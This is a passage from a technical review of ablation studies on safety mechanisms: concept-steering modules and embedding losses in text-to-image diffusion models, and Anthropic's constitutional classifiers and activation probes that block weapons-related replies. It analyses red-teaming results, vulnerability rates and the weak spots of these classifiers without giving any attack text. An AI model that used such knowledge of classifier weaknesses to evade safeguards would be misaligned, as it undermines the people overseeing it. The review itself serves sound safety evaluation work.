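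*Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (Sakurai, Yan and Xu, 2026) comes closer to this control. At each of the first 10 of 28 sampling steps, its module, T2S2, decodes the current estimate of the finished image and compares it with the word "nudity" in CLIP's embedding space. If the cosine similarity exceeds 0.19, T2S2 stops sampling and adjusts the prompt embedding by gradient descent until the similarity falls below that threshold or the module reaches its update limit. It then restarts sampling from the same initial noise with the new embedding, and repeats this cycle for a set number of rounds.

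In one ablation, Sakurai and colleagues replaced this adaptive trigger with interventions at fixed steps, using the same prompts and seeds. This tests whether choosing the step for each picture is better than choosing one step for all. It doesn't compare a gate with permanent guidance, since both versions intervene. On the adversarial P4D prompts, the adaptive trigger gave a better trade-off between running time and detected nudity.

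This is good evidence that timing matters, with some limits. Sakurai and colleagues describe the result as a better balance of safety and utility, but the plot shows only running time and nudity, not picture quality, and they give no numerical values or error bars. The chosen step also affects the updates, because a later guess is sharper and gives a different gradient. When discussing their failures, they write that separating the effects of detection timing and optimisation budget needs further analysis.

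P4D contains only harmful prompts, so this test shows little about whether the gate leaves harmless prompts alone. *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested that more directly. SafeGuider works entirely on the prompt, before sampling starts. A small classifier scores the prompt's safety from the embedding of the end-of-text token, where CLIP's text encoder gathers the meaning of the whole prompt. If the score is 0.5 or less, a search removes words until the score reaches 0.8, while keeping the embedding similar enough to the original. Otherwise the prompt goes through unchanged.

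Qi and colleagues compared the full system with a version that sends every prompt to the search. Because the module acts only once, removing the gate can't lengthen the intervention on prompts the gate would have flagged. Any difference between the two versions must come from the prompts that the gate lets through, which were 5.48% of the sexual I2P prompts and 99.85% of 2,000 harmless captions.

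| Version | Nudity removed, I2P | CLIPScore × 100, harmless captions | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No module | – | 28.41 | 64.98 |
| Search on every prompt | 83.72% | 28.29 | 87.60 |
| Gate and search | 83.33% | 28.41 | 76.85 |

The gate lowers nudity removal by 0.39 points, prevents a loss of 0.12 in CLIPScore, and saves about 11 seconds per prompt, so its clearest benefit is speed. The CLIPScore loss is small, perhaps because most harmless prompts already score above 0.8 and need few changes. A third version kept the gate and returned a black image for every flagged prompt. It blocked about as much but produced pictures for only 5.48% of the sexual prompts, so SafeGuider needs the search to answer flagged requests.

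T2S2 also shows how a gate can save computation. When Sakurai and colleagues raised the limits on rounds and updates, the median time on P4D prompts rose from 1.91 to 7.06 seconds, while it stayed between 1.8 and 1.9 seconds on harmless captions.

### What to put in place of a removed input

EBSG has no trained parts of its own, so an experimenter can set a probe to zero and it drops out of the maximum. A trained module is harder to test because its weights were learned with a value for every input. The experimenter has to choose a replacement value for the input being removed, and that choice can determine the result.

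In an invented example, a gate has learned to combine a prompt score p and an image score v as 0.6p + 0.4v, and it opens when the sum exceeds 0.5. Both scores are 0.8 for harmful requests and 0.2 for harmless ones, so the gate makes no errors. The table shows the effect of removing p in different ways.

| Replacement for p | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 100% | 0% |
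| Average of a test set with half harmful requests (0.50) | 0% | 0% |
| Average of a test set with one in ten harmful (0.26) | 100% | 0% |
| Value from a random request, half harmful | 50% | 50% |
| Best constant (anything from 0.31 to 0.69) | 0% | 0% |
| Gate retrained on v alone | 0% | 0% |

When the prompt score p is set to zero, a harmful request scores 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and the gate never opens. An experimenter would conclude that the prompt score is essential, although the image score contains the same information. The failure comes from the threshold, which was chosen during training for sums that include p. Many networks have the same weakness in a less visible form, because an input of all zeros may be unlike anything in their training data.

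An average avoids extreme values but depends on the test set. In the example, changing the share of harmful requests reverses the conclusion. The average of many prompt embeddings may also not match any real prompt.

Resampling replaces an input's value with one from another example, so each input looks normal by itself, but the combination may be misleading. For example, a harmful request with a harmless request's prompt score gets 0.12 + 0.32 = 0.44 and is wrongly allowed. The error then reflects false information as well as missing information.

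*Optimal Ablation for Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) addresses this problem by replacing the input with the constant that gives the model the lowest expected loss, so a poor choice of replacement can't inflate the loss. The experimenter should choose the constant on separate data, since fitting it to the test prompts would make the input look less important than it is.

Retraining without the input measures whether a module could do the job with the remaining information, while the other replacements measure how much the existing module relies on the input. These results can differ. In the example, the trained gate gives p more weight than v, but a gate retrained without p performs just as well. A developer deciding whether to collect an input for the next version needs the retrained result, while an operator who wants to know what happens when an input fails needs the result for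 the trained module with a realistic failure value. Retraining also adds variation between training seeds, so a single retrained model is weak evidence.

How much of the input is removed matters as much as the value that replaces it. Han and Kim (2026) showed this in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, using networks that estimate how much blood the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. The networks take 32 frames of an ultrasound video as input, and experts had outlined the ventricle in two of them. Han and Kim wanted to know whether the networks use the ventricle.

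They filled the region with pixels drawn at random from elsewhere in the same scan, which keeps the typical brightness but destroys the structure. They chose this over blacking out the region because a black patch in an ultrasound picture is itself a signal. As a control, they did the same to a region of equal area outside the ventricle, which separates the effect of losing the ventricle from the effect of altering the picture.

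For one network, the two natural ways of running this test gave opposite answers:

| Frames altered | Change from removing the ventricle, relative to the control | Cases where the estimate barely moved |
|---|---|---|
| The 2 outlined frames | 0.95 times | 95% |
| All 32 frames | 2.0 times | 62% |

When only the outlined frames were altered, the network recovered what it needed from the other 30 frames, which still showed the ventricle. That test alone would have wrongly suggested that the network ignores the ventricle. In the second row, the cases that barely moved are those in which neither the ventricle nor the region highlighted by a standard explanation method affected the estimate. Han and Kim also repeated the random filling in two independent batches and found a reliability of 0.90 to 0.98, so the result did not depend on which random pixels were drawn. Any ablation that resamples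 values needs this kind of check.

Ablations of safety modules for diffusion models can lead to the same error, because many of these modules reread their inputs at every step. If an experimenter replaces the image input in 5 of 50 steps and nothing changes, the other 45 steps may have supplied the same information. The first test is therefore to replace the input in all the steps. Replacing it in narrower windows can then show when the module uses it. Replacing the input in every step after the twentieth still leaves a trace of the original, because the module's earlier corrections are already in the partly denoised image.

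## Which auxiliary losses matter: a two-by-two test in SAGE

An experimenter can replace a module's input without changing its weights, but a training loss has already shaped those weights, so each version in a loss ablation needs its own training run. SAGE, a safety method from July 2026, has two auxiliary losses, and its developers trained all four combinations of them, which is enough to compute each loss's main effect and the interaction between them.

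### Two losses for the embedding space

Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, built SAGE on an earlier method called DES (Distorting Embedding Space). Both methods fine-tune the text encoder and leave the image network unchanged. Ahn and Jung (2025), in *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*, designed DES to move unsafe prompts away from their usual embeddings. For each unsafe training prompt, DES finds the safe prompt with the least similar embedding, s*, and computes a target

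t = s* − α · n / ‖n‖

where n is the embedding of "nudity" and α sets how far the target moves away from it. One loss pulls the unsafe prompt towards t, and another pulls the word "nudity" towards the empty prompt. A preservation loss holds each safe prompt close to its original embedding.

The preservation loss treats each safe prompt separately. Yousaf and colleagues found that safe embeddings still crowded together during training and that many prompts changed neighbours. The resulting models also scored lower on TIFA, a benchmark that checks whether an image matches the objects, counts and attributes in its prompt. SAGE adds one loss to limit crowding and another to keep each prompt's neighbours the same.

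The **spread loss** uses the embeddings zᵢ of B safe prompts, scaled to length 1, and their mean z̄:

S = (1/B) · Σ ‖zᵢ − z̄‖²

spread loss = max(0, S₀ − S)

S₀ is the spread under the original encoder, so the loss is zero unless the embeddings have contracted. Because every embedding has length 1, S equals 1 − ‖z̄‖², which is 1 minus the average cosine over all pairs of prompts, including each prompt paired with itself. The spread loss therefore controls only the average similarity.

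The **neighbour loss** controls the pattern of similarities. For each prompt in a batch, it takes the 15 prompts that the original encoder places closest. It computes the cosines of these pairs under the original encoder (c₀) and the new one (c), and rescales each set to mean 0 and variance 1:

neighbour loss = 1 − average of c · c₀ over the pairs

After the rescaling, this average is the correlation between the old and new similarities. An invented example with three prompts, where every pair counts as neighbours, shows how the losses differ:

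| Embeddings | Cosine, 1 and 2 | Cosine, 1 and 3 | Cosine, 2 and 3 | Spread loss | Neighbour loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Contracted | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Rearranged | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 2 |

The neighbour loss misses the contraction because the similarities keep their pattern, and the spread loss misses the rearrangement because the average similarity stays the same.

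SAGE computes the neighbour loss on perturbed embeddings. Ahn and Jung had found that even the safe prompts least similar to unsafe ones correlate positively with "nudity". Some of the original similarity between two safe prompts may come from a shared "nudity" component, and a loss that restores the old similarities could restore that component too. To prevent this, Yousaf and colleagues add the original "nudity" embedding to each new embedding before they compute c, but leave c₀ unperturbed. The added vector may supply the shared component, so the encoder can match the old similarities without rebuilding it.

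### Effects and interaction

Yousaf and colleagues trained on 6,911 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts for two epochs in batches of 128, which comes to about 108 updates. The table gives their results on Stable Diffusion v1.4. The unsafe rate is the average over five sets of prompts, and FID and CLIPScore are based on 10,000 images generated from ordinary captions.

| Version | TIFA | CLIPScore | Unsafe rate | FID |
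|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected model | 76.3 | 26.5 | 67.6% | 17.23 |
| Neither loss (DES) | 71.6 | 25.5 | 1.0% | 16.23 |
| Spread loss only | 74.5 | 26.2 | 1.1% | 15.74 |
| Neighbour loss only | 76.0 | 26.2 | 1.7% | 15.99 |
| Both losses (SAGE) | 75.4 | 26.4 | 1.2% | 15.93 |

On TIFA, adding the spread loss to DES gains 74.5 − 71.6 = 2.9 points. Adding it to a version that already has the neighbour loss changes the score by 75.4 − 76.0 = −0.6. The main effect is the average of these two, +1.15, and the interaction is −0.6 − 2.9 = −3.5. The neighbour loss gains 4.4 points alone and 0.9 beside the spread loss, so its main effect is +2.65. Its interaction is 0.9 − 4.4 = −3.5 again, as it must be. The same arithmetic for all four measures gives:

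| Effect | TIFA | CLIPScore | Unsafe rate, points | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread loss, added to DES | +2.9 | +0.7 | +0.1 | −0.49 |
| Spread loss, added to the neighbour loss | −0.6 | +0.2 | −0.5 | −0.06 |
| Spread loss, main effect | +1.15 | +0.45 | −0.2 | −0.28 |
| Neighbour loss, added to DES | +4.4 | +0.7 | +0.7 | −0.24 |
| Neighbour loss, added to the spread loss | +0.9 | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.19 |
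| Neighbour loss, main effect | +2.65 | +0.45 | +0.4 | −0.03 |
| Interaction | −3.5 | −0.5 | −0.6 | +0.43 |

For TIFA, a leave-one-out table would have shown only the −0.6 and the +0.9. An add-one-in table would have suggested a combined gain of 7.3 points, about twice the actual 3.8.

Part of this overlap was unavoidable. If the gains added up, SAGE would score 78.9, but a method that preserves the original embeddings can hardly beat the unprotected model's 76.3. Even if both losses together had restored the full 76.3, the interaction would have been 76.3 − 78.9 = −2.6. The remaining −0.9 is how far SAGE falls below the unprotected model.

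The losses may also overlap because each repairs some of the damage that the other is designed to repair. Yousaf and colleagues measured the embeddings of DES and SAGE, but not of the two single-loss versions. DES keeps 80% of the original spread and SAGE keeps 96%. Their overlap scores imply that a prompt keeps roughly 68% of its nearest neighbours under DES and 77% under SAGE. Measuring the neighbour-only version in the same way would show whether the neighbour loss also prevents most of the contraction. If it does, that would explain why adding the spread loss helps so little.

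Yousaf and colleagues conclude that combining the two losses gives the best trade-off, and they cite the combination's CLIPScore as the highest utility. Yet they also argue that CLIPScore misses much of the damage that TIFA detects, and the neighbour loss alone scores better on TIFA. The evidence for keeping the spread loss is therefore a CLIPScore 0.2 points higher and an unsafe rate half a point lower.

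### How much the small differences can support

TIFA scores each version on 25,829 questions about 4,081 pictures, one picture per prompt. The standard error of one version's score is between 0.27 points, if all the answers were independent, and 0.67 points, if the answers about each picture were all right or all wrong together. The difference between two versions has a standard error of 0.4 to 0.95 points, and the interaction has one of 0.5 to 1.35. So the interaction of −3.5 is unlikely to come from the choice of prompts and pictures, but the interaction of −0.6 easily could. The real standard errors may be somewhat smaller, because all versions used the same prompts and sampling seed.

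The evidence for the safety advantage is weaker than it looks because two of the five test sets are small (124 prompts for SneakyPrompt and 107 for Ring-A-Bell) and the average weights all five equally. One more unsafe picture from Ring-A-Bell raises the average by 0.19 points. Sampling error in these two sets alone gives the difference between two versions a standard error of about 0.5 points, as large as the spread loss's apparent benefit.

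None of these errors include variation between training runs, and Yousaf and colleagues report only one trained model per version. Their supplement gives an accidental estimate of this variation. It varies the number of neighbours in the neighbour loss, with both losses active:

| Neighbours per prompt | 5 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average unsafe rate | 3.8% | 1.1% | 3.3% | 3.2% | 1.4% | 4.1% | 2.3% |
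| Unsafe rate, Ring-A-Bell | 15.9% | 2.8% | 7.5% | 11.2% | 2.8% | 14.0% | 7.5% |

Going from 15 to 20 neighbours changes the loss only a little but triples the unsafe rate. The unsafe rate is almost back to its lowest value at 50 neighbours and reaches its highest at 75. This is most likely because small changes in training, including chance ones, can move the unsafe rate by several points. The standard deviation over the seven runs is 1.2 points, while the unsafe rates in the four-run table differ by at most 0.7.

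Some of that variation comes from the supplement's smaller tests, which used subsets of 250 prompts from the larger sets. But the supplement used all 107 Ring-A-Bell prompts, and the number of unsafe pictures on that set ranges from 3 to 17, which is more than sampling error would normally produce.

Yousaf and colleagues chose 15 neighbours because that run had the lowest unsafe rate of seven. The results are noisy, so the lowest rate is probably partly luck, and the prompts used to make the choice came from the same sets as the final test. Choosing the setting this way favours both versions that include the neighbour loss.

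The overlap on TIFA is therefore reasonably well supported if the training variation in TIFA, which nobody has measured, is not much larger than the sampling error. Neither the TIFA nor the safety results support a ranking of SAGE and the neighbour-only version.

Repeating the training would take little time. DES trains in 90 seconds, although Ahn and Jung wrote in their conference checklist that error bars would take too much computation. If SAGE is about as fast, training each of the four versions with five seeds would take half an hour. Testing would take much longer, because the 20 trained models would have to generate about 82,000 images for TIFA. At the speed that Na and colleagues measured for Safe Latent Diffusion, that would take about five days on one graphics processor.

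Yousaf and colleagues could also have run the ablation on Stable Diffusion v2.1, where SAGE has more room for improvement. Its unsafe rate there is 12.2%, and its TIFA score is 3.4 points below the unprotected model's. Differences between the four versions would be easier to detect on v2.1 than on v1.4, where the unsafe rates are all near 1%.

### The variants of each loss

The supplement also changes the form of each loss. These tests use the same small prompt sets as the sweep above, with 15 neighbours.

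| Version | Average unsafe rate | Unsafe rate, Ring-A-Bell | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 1.1% | 2.8% | 26.4 |
| Spread loss that also penalises expansion | 2.4% | 3.7% | 25.9 |
| Neighbour loss without the perturbation | 4.3% | 14.0% | 26.5 |

Yousaf and colleagues explain the second row by saying that the encoder needs freedom to expand its embeddings while it adapts. But the alternative loss, (S − S₀)², also differs from theirs in strength. If the spread has fallen by 0.1, their loss has a slope of magnitude 1 and the squared loss has a slope of magnitude 0.2, so at the same weight the squared loss opposes the contraction one fifth as strongly.

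This difference in strength probably matters more, because SAGE keeps the spread close to its original value throughout training, so there is seldom much expansion to penalise. A matched control would use the absolute difference |S − S₀|, which penalises contraction with the same slope and adds only a penalty on expansion.

The last row is weak evidence for the perturbation. Removing it raises the number of unsafe Ring-A-Bell pictures from 3 to 15, but the perturbed versions with 5 and 75 neighbours produced 17 and 15, with average unsafe rates of 3.8% and 4.1%. The perturbation may well help, as the reasoning behind it is sensible, but the single unperturbed run looks much like an unlucky perturbed one. Training each version with several seeds would settle the matter.

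The sweep does not show that the loss should be limited to neighbours either. With 100 neighbours, the loss covers 79% of the other prompts in a batch of 128, and this version was safer than those with 20 or 25 neighbours. None of these variant tests report TIFA, the measure on which the neighbour loss had its largest effect.

### Retuning the weights after a removal

SAGE's full training objective is a weighted sum:

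total loss = safety loss + λᵤ · preservation loss + λₛ · spread loss + λₗ · neighbour loss

The safety loss combines the two DES losses that act on unsafe prompts and on "nudity". Removing the spread loss by setting λₛ to zero also changes the balance between safety and preservation. As with EBSG, the other settings may suit only the full version.

The neighbour-only version might, for example, reach SAGE's unsafe rate of 1.2% with a slightly lower λₗ. The spread loss would be unnecessary if that version's TIFA score stayed above 75.4, but worth keeping if the score dropped to 74. We can't tell from the published table which would happen, because it has only one weight setting per version.

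The DES row has a similar problem because it may differ from the other rows in λᵤ as well as in the two added losses. Yousaf and colleagues use the original DES model for this row and do not give their own loss weights. Ahn and Jung give the preservation loss a weight of 0.3 and the other two losses 0.7, which corresponds to λᵤ = 0.43 in SAGE's formula.

A larger λᵤ is also the most important missing control. If every safe prompt kept its original direction, the spread and all the similarities would stay the same, and the two new losses would have nothing to correct. Some of SAGE's gain on TIFA may therefore come from putting more weight on preservation. To test this, an experimenter could train DES with several values of λᵤ and plot TIFA against the unsafe rate. SAGE's added losses would be useful if SAGE's curve lay above the DES curve.

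For a fair comparison, each version should get the same number of tuning attempts on prompts outside the final test. DES needs a sweep of λᵤ, and the single-loss versions need sweeps of λₛ or λₗ. For the full version, multiplying λₛ and λₗ by the same factor gives a simple curve but leaves their ratio untested. The experimenter should then fix the chosen weights and retrain each version with new seeds.

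### Separating the share of unsafe training images from their number

The same two-by-two arithmetic works for training data. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained text-to-image models from scratch on collections with different amounts of unsafe material and tested each model on 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them adversarial. Adding unsafe images to a collection raises both their number and their share, so they also varied the collection's size. Four of their seven main runs form a two-by-two design. Each entry gives the unsafe rate of the model's pictures, followed by the number of unsafe training images.

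| Size of collection | 1.2% unsafe | 9.6% unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| About 8 million | 20.6% (96,000) | 26.4% (829,000) |
| 1 million | 21.5% (12,000) | 26.2% (96,000) |

Two of the collections each contain 96,000 unsafe images, but their unsafe rates are 20.6% and 26.2%, so the number of unsafe images can't explain the difference. The main effect is (5.8 + 4.7)/2 = 5.25 points for the larger share and (0.9 − 0.2)/2 = 0.35 points for the smaller collection. The interaction is −1.1 points with a standard error of about 0.85, so there is little evidence that the effect of the share depends on the size of the collection. At 100,000 images and a share of 1.2%, the rate rose to 23.5%, which may reflect a less varied collection.

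The share of unsafe images is still confounded with total exposure to them. Every model trained for 100,000 steps on batches of 256, or 25.6 million image presentations, so a higher share also meant more presentations of unsafe images. Each image appeared about 3 times in training on the large collection and about 26 times on the small one.

Friedrich and colleagues therefore trained another model with a share of 0.6% for twice as long. Its exposure doubled between 100,000 and 200,000 steps, but its unsafe rate rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%. At 100,000 steps, doubling the share to 1.2% instead increased the unsafe rate by 1.6 points, and a share of 9.6% increased it by 7.0 points. The 1.6-point increase is slightly less than two standard errors, but the 7.0-point increase is clear evidence that the share matters more than exposure.

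Removing every image that the main classifier flagged still left an unsafe rate of 16.6%. A stricter filter, which kept only images that four classifiers all considered safe, lowered it to 13.6%. Friedrich and colleagues also trained the model with different text encoders, on both filtered and unfiltered data:

| Text encoder | No flagged images | 1.2% unsafe images | Effect of unsafe images |
|---|---|---|---|
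| T5-Gemma (default) | 16.6% | 20.6% | +4.0 |
| CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% | +3.8 |
| SafeCLIP | 9.6% | 13.0% | +3.4 |

SafeCLIP is CLIP fine-tuned for safety, so ordinary CLIP is a better control for it than T5-Gemma. Of the 7.0-point drop from T5-Gemma to SafeCLIP on filtered data, 1.9 points come from the switch to CLIP and 5.1 from the safety tuning. On unfiltered data, the safety tuning lowers the rate by 5.5 points. The interaction is −0.4 points with a standard error of about 0.7, so the effects of filtering and safety tuning appear to be additive, unlike those of SAGE's two losses.

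Variation between training runs also limits the encoder comparison, because each combination with CLIP or SafeCLIP was trained only once. Friedrich and colleagues retrained the default model on filtered data with four more seeds and sampled each model with five seeds. The first row and first column of their published matrix are identical, probably because of a copying error. Without those entries, the four retrained models average between about 15% and 19%. The 1.9-point gap between T5-Gemma and CLIP could therefore easily be chance, though the 5.1-point gap between CLIP and SafeCLIP is less likely to be.

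In the first version of the paper, from May 2026, Friedrich and colleagues attributed the remaining 16.6% to the text encoder. In the revised version, they tested this more directly by computing the direction that separates 400 unsafe prompts from 400 safe ones in T5-Gemma's embeddings and removing it during sampling. The unsafe rate was 15.6% before removal and 16.8% after. Removing a random direction of the same size gave 15.4%. Each figure has a margin of about 1.1 points.

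Friedrich and colleagues now attribute much of the remaining rate to the image model, which may combine harmless elements from its training data into harmful pictures. But their test removed only one direction, whereas SafeCLIP's training changed the embeddings much more broadly, so the encoder may still contribute through features the test left in place.

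## Inputs, losses and smoothing in a language-model safety classifier

Researchers can run the same kinds of ablation on language-model safety classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests several parts of a system that guards Anthropic's Claude models by blocking replies that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

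### A cheap probe and a costlier classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the first generation, which used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's reply. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. Some replies look harmless on their own and can be understood only with the prompt.

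The final system has two stages. The first is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations that the guarded model computes anyway:

z = W · ψ + b

Here ψ contains the activations from all layers at one token, and W and b are learned parameters. A higher score z (a logit) means the exchange looks more harmful. When the score passes a threshold, the system calls the second stage, a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

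The probe takes very little compute. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, it needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

### Comparing detection at an equal false-refusal rate

An operator can make any classifier catch more harm by lowering its threshold, but it will then refuse more harmless requests too. Suppose two developers test classifiers A and B on the same 1,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless exchanges, with these invented results:

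| Classifier | Harm caught when it refuses 10 harmless exchanges (0.1%) | Harm caught when it refuses 100 (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 96% |
| B | 85% | 94% |

A catches more than B at either refusal rate. But if A's developer reports the first column and B's developer the second, B seems better, at 94% against 90%, only because its threshold is lower.

In their component tests, Cunningham and colleagues set every threshold so that the classifier refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. Setting such a low rate accurately takes a lot of data. With 10,000 harmless conversations, the threshold depends on only the ten highest-scoring ones, so the true refusal rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.17%.

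Two classifiers with equal refusal rates on one set of harmless conversations may have different rates on another. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores of 895 harmful chemistry exchanges with those of several harmless sets. The measure, log-space AUROC, summarises detection at false-refusal rates from 0.1% to 10%. On Llama 3.1, the paper's new probe scored 99.9% against exam questions, 87.6% against random WildChat conversations and 68.0% against WildChat conversations about chemistry. The ranking of methods also changed with the harmless set. An older probe scored slightly higher than the new one against one set of chemistry texts (95.4% to 94.5%) but clearly lower against a set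 of difficult science questions (75.7% to 81.2%).

Ordinary AUROC is the chance that a random harmful exchange scores higher than a random harmless one. It can hide large differences between classifiers, because most of it reflects false-refusal rates that no operator would accept. In biology tests by He and colleagues, AUROC rose only from 97.4% to 98.2%, but detection at a 1% false-refusal rate improved by about 36%.

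### Reading the prompt and the reply together

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack four complete systems. They counted a high-risk vulnerability when one attack obtained answers to more than five of eight test questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. Cost is given relative to that of the first system.

| System | Vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per 1,000 attempts | Cost | Refusals in production |
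|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both external classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with the probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The first two rows test the effect of the input. Reading the whole exchange cut the vulnerability rate by just over half, but the second rate is based on only two vulnerabilities. If both systems were equally robust, the exchange classifier would still have had two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time.

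Together, the three systems that read the whole exchange had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. This is better evidence, because a result at least this favourable would occur by chance about 4% of the time. But Cunningham and colleagues changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions before testing the last two systems.

The first two systems also differed in classifier size and in the model being guarded. The old reply classifier was smaller than Claude Haiku 3.5, the model on which the exchange classifier was based. The guarded model changed from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the change of guarded model matters little, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier, but this argument doesn't apply to the difference in classifier size.

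A cleaner test would be to train one Haiku-sized classifier on replies alone and another on whole exchanges, and set both to the same false-refusal rate. Scoring stored attack attempts with both would give far more data than counting rare vulnerabilities.

### Loss weighting and smoothing in the probe

The probe has to score every token, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless passage and only one later turns harmful. With an ordinary loss, the passage is trained on both labels, which pushes its predicted probability of harm towards 0.5.

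Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways. First, they smooth the scores by replacing each logit with the average z̄ of the last 16. A single token with a logit of 8 after fifteen tokens at −2 then gets −1.4 and causes no alarm, while sixteen tokens at 1 still average 1. Second, they weight the loss at each position t by

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σ exp(z̄)

where the sum runs over all positions in the exchange. The table shows the effect on an invented exchange with smoothed scores of −3, −3 and 3.

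| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with these weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.05 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.05 | 3.03 |

In the harmful exchange, the weighted loss hardly penalises the low scores at the start, where nothing harmful may have happened yet. In the harmless exchange, the high score is a false alarm, and the weighting nearly triples the loss. This weighting suits a system in which a single alarm stops the reply.

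Cunningham and colleagues trained one probe with smoothing, one with weighting, one with both and one with neither. They tested the probes on about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose attempts they hadn't used in training. The probe with both let through the fewest attacks, about 1.4%. The probe with neither let through the most, and the other two fell in between. These four combinations are enough to estimate how smoothing and weighting interact, but the researchers printed only the 1.4% figure and plotted the rest, so readers can't calculate the interaction accurately.

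Other runs support the chosen settings. A window of about 16 tokens worked better than much shorter or longer ones, and the weighted loss beat two losses based on the highest score so far. Using only half or a quarter of the layers let more attacks through.

The smoothing result probably reflects only the effect of smoothing during training. Cunningham and colleagues evaluated their probes with a running average, so even the scores of the probe trained without smoothing seem to have been smoothed in the test. Training a probe with smoothing and then testing its raw scores would show how much the running average contributes during use.

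He and colleagues give exact figures for a related ablation. They kept the 16-token windows but replaced the weighting with the average of the eight highest-scoring windows, so that one suspicious phrase has less influence. They also added a penalty on the variance of scores within harmless exchanges. The first four columns of figures are log-space AUROC in percent for chemistry, and the last three are calculated from them.

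| Model | Weighted loss | Weighted loss, penalty | Top eight | Top eight, penalty | Main effect, top eight | Main effect, penalty | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.93 | 79.30 | 80.96 | 81.68 | +2.21 | +0.55 | +0.35 |
| Qwen3 8B | 73.45 | 74.37 | 75.52 | 76.22 | +1.96 | +0.81 | −0.22 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 76.41 | 77.29 | 77.60 | 78.14 | +1.02 | +0.71 | −0.34 |

Both changes help on all three models, and their effects are roughly additive. The evidence is weakest for Llama, where the standard deviations range from 1.1 to 2.8 points. In the top-eight version, the variance penalty no longer helped when it was also applied to harmful exchanges. He et al. explain that real evidence of harm may be spread over separate parts of a conversation.

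The choice of activations mattered more than either change. Probes can read the residual stream (the running total passed from layer to layer) or the output that a particular block adds to it. In the chemistry tests, switching from the residual stream to the outputs of the feed-forward blocks raised the score by 6.6 to 12 points. In biology, the best alternative to the residual stream gained only 1.5 to 3.6 points. He and colleagues chose the activations that performed best in each domain, so these gains may be somewhat overstated.

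*SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group, raises another concern about Anthropic's weighting. Early in training, a token may get a high score by accident, and the weighting then gives it too much influence. SingProbe starts with nearly equal weights and strengthens the weighting as the predictions spread out. Its developers also retrained Anthropic's method on the same architecture and data, so the comparison between the two training methods is fair. But the comparison can't show the effect of the gradual start alone, because SingProbe also computes its weights from probabilities instead of logits.

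### Combining classifiers and counting the cost

Cunningham and colleagues also tested weighted averages of two classifiers' logits. Combining the probe with the Haiku 4.5 classifier let through far fewer attacks than either did alone. Combining the Haiku classifier with a smaller external one helped only modestly, so the gain depends on which classifiers are combined.

They attribute the difference to complementary information, because the probe ranked exchanges less like the Haiku classifier than the smaller classifier did. But the probe was also more accurate on its own than the smaller classifier. A second Haiku classifier, trained with a different seed, would be a closer control. They also chose each pair's weights on the test data, which favours combinations over single classifiers. This bias is probably small for the probe and the Haiku classifier, because equal weights worked almost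 as well as the best ones.

Such an ablation should report the compute used in a separate column. A first stage that only screens exchanges can miss harm but can't find any that the second stage would have missed. Like a mask, it will therefore seem to have no effect or to make the classifier worse if the test measures only detection.

The published compute figures show where the savings came from. Compute use was 150 for the exchange classifier, and a newer model with a more efficient pipeline cut it to about 50. Adding a lighter external classifier as a first stage reduced it to 27.8. That first stage accounted for 77% of the remaining compute, so replacing it with a probe that uses almost none would leave 6.4. The probe also sent only 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, compared with about 10% before, which lowers the total to the reported 3.5.

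The probe cut the two-stage system's compute to an eighth. The evidence that it also made the system more robust is weak, because one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts with the probe is statistically indistinguishable from five in 569,000 without it. The system with the probe also refused more production traffic (0.050% against 0.036%), so a lower effective threshold may explain part of any gain in robustness.

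The choice of baseline matters for refusals too. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the refusal rate fell by 87%, from 0.38% in the original system to 0.05%. The drop is about a third if the baseline is instead the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own version of the older design.

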